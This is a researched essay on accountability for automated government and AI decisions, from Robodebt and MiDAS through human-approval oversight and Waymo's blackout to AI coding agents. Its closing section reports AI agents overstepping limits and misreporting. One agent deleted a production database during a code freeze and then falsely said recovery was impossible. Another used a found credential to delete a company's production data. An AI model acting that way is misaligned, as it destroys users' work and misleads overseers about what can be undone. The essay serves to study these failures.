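A government agency that wrongly takes money from someone can usually pay it back and correct its records. But repaying the money or clearing a false record of fraud doesn't restore a job or home that the person lost in the meantime.

Programmes in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands all harmed people in this way while trying to recover overpaid benefits. They failed for different reasons, so they are a good test of whether the legitimacy of carrying out a decision matters more than the quality of the decision.

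### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme now known as Robodebt. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100. (These rates are invented.) A woman works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much would be entitled to only:

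500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

The software calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $5,850, although she reported her income truthfully and owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $6,435.

A man who secretly earned $1,000 every fortnight, and claimed the full benefit for 13 of them, would have the same tax record, but he really would owe $5,850. Nobody can use the annual figure to tell the two people apart.

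Before Robodebt, officers used mismatches like these only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for exact pay records if necessary. The new scheme called for 866,857 reviews and left recipients to disprove the debt, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. Some reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

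The debt went ahead unless the recipient stopped it. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have expected most debts to be based on averaged income. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online version had received debts based on averages. Some had logged on and confirmed their annual income without any warning that the software would then average it.

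Australia's national government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class-action settlement.

Before the scheme began, in late 2014, government lawyers advised that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned income averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

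Recipients could appeal, and some won, but a successful appeal could cancel only that person's debt. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped the scheme, so the software went on averaging other recipients' income.

### What the refunds left behind

In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. In 2020 it promised to cancel all debts based on averaging and refund what it had collected. It paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

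The Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the Robodebt scheme (The Daily Aus, *'Crude and cruel'*, 2023). The latest settlement allows claims by people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a debt from the scheme materially contributed to that death. Beach approved the settlement in June 2026 but wrote that no sum could ever be adequate for the suffering (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm, or ask for an individual assessment. The last individual payments are due by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

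Evidence of what officials had known also took years to emerge. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. With these, the claimants were able to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Beach considered that claim especially strong for the period from 2017, but because of the settlement, no court ruled on it.

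### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. For almost two years the software could find someone guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. It compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

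The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and reversed about 93% of them. It also reversed about 44% of a second group of findings, in which employees had played some part. A reversed finding doesn't prove that the person was paid the right amount, since an honest mistake can also cause an overpayment. By the time of the reversals, the agency had taken wages and tax refunds, and some of the accused had filed for bankruptcy.

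Grant Bauserman sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which had seized his tax refunds, on behalf of people in the same position. The agency had withdrawn its finding against him, so the dispute was largely about whether returning the money was enough. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. Due process roughly means fair notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

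In an earlier ruling in the same case, from 2019, the court held that the time limit for suing started when the money was seized, not when the agency sent its letters. Otherwise, people who never saw the letters might have lost the right to sue before they knew they had a claim.

### Would accurate estimates have saved Robodebt?

If Robodebt had pursued only people like the man who secretly earned $1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have calculated each debt exactly. But the decisions would still have been invalid under the declarations in Murphy's judgment if officials had relied only on the annual tax figure and had no evidence that the person's earnings were steady.

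The Commonwealth argued that some people owed the money, including four of the people who brought the class action, and that it could therefore keep what it had taken. The settlement left that argument undecided, and the government refunded debts based on averaging anyway. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that a correct result does not make an unauthorised act lawful. MiDAS is a weaker test because it denied people a fair procedure but also got 93% of its fraud findings wrong, which even perfect notices would not have justified.

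Authority and accuracy were not completely separate in Robodebt, though. APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator, summarises the Royal Commission as finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the rules for calculating income. Both failures had the same source. The law required evidence of actual fortnightly income because an average can be badly wrong, so the limit on officials' authority was also a rule about the quality of their evidence. Other data could not replace that evidence, just as it could not replace the requirement that someone verify the context before the platform disabled the user account.

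Officials could sometimes correct the legal defect by making a new decision. Murphy regarded a recalculated debt as valid if the recipient had sent in payslips that proved it. The 2021 settlement paid nothing to people who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken. Under the 2026 settlement, they can receive A$1,000 or more if they show that the original, unlawful demand caused them loss. That seems right, because an unlawful demand can harm even someone who owes money.

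Parliament could also have tried to authorise averaging. The woman in the example would then have faced the same false debt of $5,850, but a law would have supported it. Something similar happened in the Netherlands.

### When the courts approve the rule

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and settles the exact amount later. For years it demanded that parents repay the whole year's allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their own share in full. For example, a family that received €10,000 and fell €300 short on its share could have to repay all of it.

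From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Employees checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, and the repayment rule determined how much a mistake would cost. The authority also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them repayment plans.

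The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had never required it. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the March election and stayed in office.

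The state has offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, but some had lost their homes or marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,675 children from affected families whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2021. That figure doesn't show that the debts caused the placements, and a later comparison with similar families found no higher rate of child-protection measures on average.

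For most of that period, an official could have cited a statute and judgments from the highest court as authority for reclaiming the whole allowance. If execution legitimacy means only that courts at the time read the law as allowing the act, the Dutch repayments had it. The affair is the strongest of the three cases against relying on authority alone. A test for acts that can ruin a family also needs to include proportion, meaning whether the consequence fits what the person did.

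### What has to happen before the act

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation had undermined the procedures that protect people from government mistakes. Programmers had become unofficial lawmakers. In Colorado they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, and neither the public nor elected officials had reviewed them. Citron proposed several safeguards:

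- Software should record which rules and facts produced each decision, so that a notice can give the actual reasons.
- Officials who hear appeals should learn how automated systems fail, and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.
- Agencies should test their software before using it and let outsiders inspect the rules.

A notice with reasons would have helped many of Robodebt's targets. The woman in the example could have compared her accurate reports with the line "we assume you earned $1,000 in each fortnight" and seen at once what was wrong. The actual debt notices didn't explain the calculation. They mentioned a right of review, but that is little use to someone who can't tell what to dispute, and no use to someone who has moved and never receives the letter.

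US courts have long disagreed about whether officials must hold a hearing before they act. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because a person with no other income may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. Six years later, in *Mathews v Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The majority noted that a claimant who won would receive all the missing payments. A dissenting judge replied that George Eldridge, his wife and their children had already lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

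Another remedy is to suspend the decision while the person challenges it. In Germany an objection normally suspends the decision, although there are exceptions for taxes and for cases where the agency gives written reasons for acting at once. In the Netherlands it normally does not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials stop recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue.

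Suspension protects only people who object, and most of Robodebt's targets did not respond. An agency also needs a rule that officials cannot treat silence as evidence of a debt and must have other evidence before collecting it. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about biometric checks for welfare. If people must pass the check to receive benefits, those who fail it because of a technical error are refused unless they can prove their identity another way.

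### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

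These protections have limits. Human intervention may come only after the decision has taken effect, and a national law with adequate safeguards could authorise a scheme that works largely as Robodebt did. The word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, even a token one.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of that problem in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA refused to explain in detail how it had calculated the score and said it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

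Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. A score looks like a proposal in Wu and colleagues' five stages, but the court considered what usually happened after a score was issued. The ruling makes the company that understands the calculation accountable for it.

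The phrase "draws strongly" leaves room for argument, because a lender can claim it weighed the score against other facts. The most useful evidence would be how often the lender departs from the score. If it refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score, a low score makes refusal nearly certain before an employee opens the file. The Dutch model is harder to classify, because its score led to an investigation and not directly to a repayment demand.

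In February 2025 the same court ruled that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not use it to contest the result.

### Who pays for the delay?

Hearings and suspensions cost money, and some people will use them to put off paying what they owe. The majority in *Mathews* worried that the cost might come out of the funds for people who deserve help. This objection is serious, and the answer to it depends on how often the agency is wrong.

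Suppose each debt is $2,000 and waiting for a hearing makes the agency lose 10% of every valid debt, or $200. If *q* is the share of debts that are wrong and *H* is the lasting harm from collecting a wrong one, beyond the money itself, waiting is better when *qH* is greater than 200(1 − *q*).

| Share of debts that are wrong | Waiting is better if the lasting harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2% | $9,800 |
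| 20% | $800 |
| 93% | $15 |

An agency that is wrong 2% of the time could reasonably collect most debts immediately, but not from someone who would lose their home. At MiDAS's error rate for fraud findings, almost any harm would justify waiting. But agencies often don't know their own error rate, and Michigan learned how high its rate was only after it had punished thousands of people. Suspending only disputed debts would also cost less than the objection suggests, because people who dispute a debt are probably more likely to have been wrongly charged.

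Another of Citron's answers to the cost argument was that if one person's hearing exposes a faulty rule in the software, correcting that rule helps everyone the software would have treated the same way. If the Australian government had acted on the first of the 29 tribunal decisions, it could have avoided much of the cost of refunds and settlements.

Delay does the most damage to people applying for help, because they are safer receiving money than waiting for it. An agency can let software approve straightforward claims immediately and require an official to examine any refusal. It can also make provisional payments while it checks a claim. But the Dutch allowance was also a provisional payment, which is how parents ended up owing a whole year's money at once. An agency that pays first therefore needs a limit on how much it can later take back from someone who claimed honestly.

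## Does human approval make an irreversible action accountable?

After an automated system does lasting harm, people often propose requiring human approval of its actions. German law already requires such approval for some manoeuvres by driverless vehicles, and EU rules require it before a trading firm releases a blocked order. Approval gives a forum a named person to question, but someone who barely looked at the request will be able to say little about why the action went ahead.

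### What does an approver need?

Suppose the housing association's software cannot end a tenancy until an officer clicks "approve". The click is a real decision only if the officer has five things:

1. Time before the point of no return. An officer who opens the request after the clearance firm has emptied the flat isn't deciding anything.
2. Information. If the officer sees only the software's own summary, they will probably repeat its mistake about the two tenants with the same name.
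3. Competence, which includes knowing how this software tends to go wrong.
4. Power to refuse. The tenancy has to continue if the officer says no, and also if the officer says nothing.
5. No penalty for refusing. If approval takes one click, while a refusal takes a four-page form and spoils the officer's re-letting figures, most officers will learn to approve.

The last condition still allows people to question a refusal. A wrong refusal keeps a family on the waiting list, so the officer should be ready to explain it, just as whoever sets a refinery's trips should have to justify false trips.

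Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* covers some of the five conditions much better than others:

| Condition | What Article 14 asks for |
|---|---|
| Time | No minimum; a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state |
| Information | Overseers can monitor the system and interpret its output correctly |
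| Competence | They can understand its capacities and limits, and stay aware that people over-rely on such systems |
| Power to refuse | They can disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system |
| No penalty | Nothing |

The missing time limit matters most for irreversible actions, because a power to "reverse" an output is useless once the output can't be reversed. A court might read a time requirement into the rule that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", or into the rule that oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. Until a court does, a provider can argue that a stop button is enough even if nobody could press it in time. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but overseers are less free to use their authority to refuse an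 action if their managers count refusals.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval before action in only one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match is most likely to get someone arrested or deported.

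These duties have not started yet. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. That leaves time to settle how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that the staff took a course, but not whether they would notice a mistake.

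### How well do people check?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on it, mostly from aviation and other control tasks. They found it in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had never had an aid. The students with the aid had evidently come to rely on it instead of watching the gauges themselves.

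Language models can have a similar effect on professionals. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, had been taught to question its advice, and were free to ignore it. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but it suggests that a training course is weak evidence of competence.

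Developers of AI agents have started to publish how often users approve their agents' actions. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe.

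In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline usually called approval fatigue.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests, and it reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. A person guarding their own files might well do better than 13.6%. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

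Claude Code users were much more critical of whole plans than of small requests, and rejected 39% of the plans. Some presumably just wanted a different feature, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, but it suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a small request that follows dozens of others. Many users avoid the small requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

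Similar things happen in firms with far more money at risk, as when Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them. He also argued that the policies did harm, because the promise of a human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and shift the blame for its errors. Green proposed that an agency should first show that the software is appropriate at all, then provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

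That puts the burden of proof in the right place for irreversible actions, because an agency that waits for complaints won't learn that its reviewers miss things until people have been hurt. Anthropic's planted command shows that evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes can be easy to get. The housing association could slip a few invented tenants into its officers' queue, each with a clear sign that they still live in the flat, and count how many the officers catch.

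### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

All the people in those experiments had time to answer, but driverless taxis in San Francisco sent requests for human confirmation faster than people could respond.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of the city on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and it stays where it is until the worker answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the worker sends the car guidance but doesn't drive it.

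The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the CPUC, the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) filed two weeks later, and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit (2026) published.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2.20 | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to spend time moving a Waymo car. |
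| About 5.00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. |
| 5.14 | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5.43 | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5.46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine. |
| 5.55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or call them back. |
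| 8.24 | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear. |

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself; people had to fetch it after the other 60 or so. Several news reports misreported the 1,593 stops as 1,500 stranded cars. Waymo also notes that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic.

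The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle ran 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA accepts that the effect of the stopped cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, which filled the streets and raised the number of emergency calls to about 40% above normal. Most of those calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

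Experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo has consistently blamed the backlog of requests, which fits the sudden change at about 5 p.m. This explanation is also less comfortable for Waymo, because the company had chosen the rule that produced the requests. Waymo says it set up these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars, and was now adapting them to its current scale. By then it had about 1,000 cars in the city. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that this was not a rare event, since California loses power all the time.

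Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to tell the CPUC how many cars had stopped, because it considered the number a trade secret. It disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, complained that the company had still not revealed how many requests its cars made, how long the answers took, or how many cars got stuck at junctions. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how close to its limit the system runs on a normal day.

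### When everyone asks at once

Since Waymo's own figures aren't public, here is an invented example. Remote workers can clear *s* = 40 requests a minute, and on a normal day they receive 30. A power cut raises the number of requests to *a* = 60 a minute. After *t* = 30 minutes, the number waiting is:

*Q* = (*a* − *s*)*t* = (60 − 40) × 30 = 600

A car that asks now has to wait for all of them:

*W* = *Q* / *s* = 600 / 40 = 15 minutes

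Demand has only doubled from normal, but the wait has grown from a few seconds to a quarter of an hour. Even if demand then drops back to 30 requests a minute, the workers shorten the queue by only 10 requests a minute and need another hour to clear it. The real queue may have been worse, because a stopped car holds up others, which may then request help too.

The workers could try to go faster. If there are 20 of them, they can spend 30 seconds on each request at their normal maximum of 40 a minute. To handle 60 a minute, they would have to cut that to 20 seconds. An organisation under this pressure therefore gets late approvals, careless ones, or both.

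A company can plan its staffing well and still have too few people to respond when many cars need help at once. In March 2026 Waymo had about 70 people available at any time to help its cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* puts the fleet at about 3,000. One person for every 43 cars is probably plenty when cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut gives hundreds of them a reason to ask for help at the same time.

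According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote workers for catastrophic failures, and she and Koopman think companies should need additional permits as their fleets grow. More staff would help, but an earthquake could produce far more requests than a power outage and might also cut off the remote workers.

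What the system does while it waits matters at least as much, and a car waiting in the middle of a junction is not safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, the stopped state that a driverless car falls back on. He distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help from one that merely pauses.

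Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required companies to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. This should get a blocked ambulance moving sooner, but it doesn't limit how long a car can sit in a junction waiting for a response to its own request. Waymo cars were caught in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations that year, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

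### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when something goes wrong, despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

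One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received its signal to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the light indicated a command, but the operators thought it indicated a change. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the main factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures and the control room's design.

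Requiring approval makes it easy to set up a moral crumple zone. A company can add a permission request to its software in an afternoon, and its log will then show that the user authorised the action that caused the damage. If the company's own tests show that people catch only one dangerous command in twenty after a long session, it has little justification for blaming a user who missed one.

The idea can also excuse too much. The safety driver in Tempe had one clear duty but was watching a video. The five conditions help to distinguish such cases from those where the organisation is at fault. An approver who had the time, the information, the competence and a free choice, and still approved carelessly, deserves blame. If the organisation withheld any of these, it should answer for the result, even though someone else gave the approval.

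The nearest human does not always take the blame. In San Francisco, officials mostly criticized the company rather than the remote workers, some of whom were in the Philippines. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That statement covers the unanswered phone calls, but it doesn't obviously cover the more important decision to let cars wait for permission in the middle of a junction.

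### What should people approve?

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would have made things safer that night. He has a point about dark traffic lights, which the cars mostly handled well on their own. But this doesn't apply to every irreversible action, because human approval works much better when requests are rare, the action can wait, and a mistake would be serious.

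Ending a tenancy meets all three conditions. If the association ends 150 abandoned tenancies a year, an officer who spends an hour visiting each flat needs about four working weeks. That is a small burden compared with the harm of one wrongful eviction, and the visit gives the officer information that the software didn't have. A hospital deciding whether to switch off a patient's life support, or a company about to delete its only copy of its customer records, also has time for someone to check properly.

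A second approver can help, but only if both people really check. Two careful reviewers who each catch 90% of mistakes would together catch 99%, while two who each catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would catch only about 25%. Both figures assume the reviewers work independently, which is hard when the second can see that a colleague has already approved. The Article 14 rule on biometric matches sensibly requires separate verification. Banks often split the task instead, so that one employee enters a large payment and another releases it.

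When actions are too frequent or too fast for people to approve each one, they can approve limits instead. Engineers do this when they set a relay, and customers do it when they give a shopping agent a maximum price. Similarly, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and instruct its whole fleet, so cars that meet dark traffic signals there no longer need individual approval. One decision then covers thousands of crossings, and people can spend several minutes on it without leaving a car stuck in a junction.

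*AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, an opinion piece in TechFinitive by software entrepreneur Petr Svoboda, makes a general case for this. Svoboda argues that requiring a person to approve every act recreates the queue that automation was supposed to remove. If people approve limits instead, they still make a decision, but earlier, and whoever accepted the risk of those limits remains accountable for what happens within them. Svoboda founded a company that sells a platform for making software changes, so he isn't neutral, but San Francisco's experience supports his point about the queue.

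His own example also shows how limits approved in advance can fail. A logistics system makes a type of scheduling change that the company has already authorised, and eight hours later staff discover that it has been miscalculating customs duties. The system stayed within its limits, but the people who wrote them hadn't thought of customs duties, and no one was reviewing the individual change. A mistake in an approved limit also recurs wherever the limit applies. If Waymo marked the wrong district as blacked out, every car there could misjudge the same junctions, whereas one bad answer from a remote worker affects one car.

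Approving a limit therefore needs more care than approving any single action under it. It is worth having two people approve the limit, and it should have an end date because the conditions that made it reasonable can change. Waymo's confirmation rule limited what its cars could do alone, and it made sense for a small fleet. If the rule had expired whenever the fleet doubled, somebody would have had to work out, well before the power cut, how many cars might request confirmation at the same time.

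## What changes when the actor is a general-purpose AI agent?

Nobody can list beforehand everything an AI agent might do, whereas a grid relay can open one circuit breaker and Knight Capital's router could only send orders for shares. An agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's cloud account. It chooses each step after receiving the result of the last, so the number of possible sequences grows with every step. For example, an agent that uses one of 20 tools at each of ten steps has about ten trillion (20¹⁰) possible sequences of tools, not counting the different commands it could give each one.

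The people who deploy an agent don't choose its route to the goal. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that every unstated assumption in an instruction leaves room for interpretation. In his view, much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in the gaps that people left.

An agent's authority often comes from credentials that people created for another purpose. A utility installs a relay to protect a particular line, and that purpose defines what the relay may do. An agent, however, may use a developer's login or a token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another. Either may give the agent far more access than the task requires, so a server can accept as genuine a command that nobody with the right to give it has authorized. The signed mandates for shopping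 agents at least state what the agent may buy, whereas a token normally shows only whose account it belongs to and what it can access.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), which reproduces a report by The Register. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. The agent deleted his production database, which held the app's live data.

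According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent then replied that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that every version of this one was gone. Both statements were false. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand and said he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, though it contained real data, and that he lost around 100 hours of work.

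The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database from scratch instead of restoring a good backup. The agent that caused a loss is therefore an unreliable source on whether anyone can reverse it.

His instruction had existed only as words in a conversation. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, so nothing prevented the agent's command from deleting the real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

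Even a successful rollback can delete legitimate work. The Stack quotes a warning that Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. Waghmare and Sufi similarly found that restoring an old file deleted a colleague's paragraph.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own. It found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database.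 Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that his company had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The Daily WTF quotes his complaint that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes. Railway largely accepts this complaint. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had the widest access Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

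Railway's server checked for authorisation and accepted the token, but PocketOS had never decided to let an agent delete its customers' bookings. Execution legitimacy depends on what the people responsible meant to permit, and a valid token is only evidence of that. Here it was bad evidence, because PocketOS didn't know what the token allowed.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. The volume also contained its own backups, so one command deleted the data and the backups. The most recent other copy that PocketOS could find was months old.

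Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. It keeps off-site copies of customers' data, whether or not they have set up backups, in case a fire or hardware failure destroys a data centre. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reports that some recent data could not be fully recovered, perhaps because it describes an earlier stage of the recovery.

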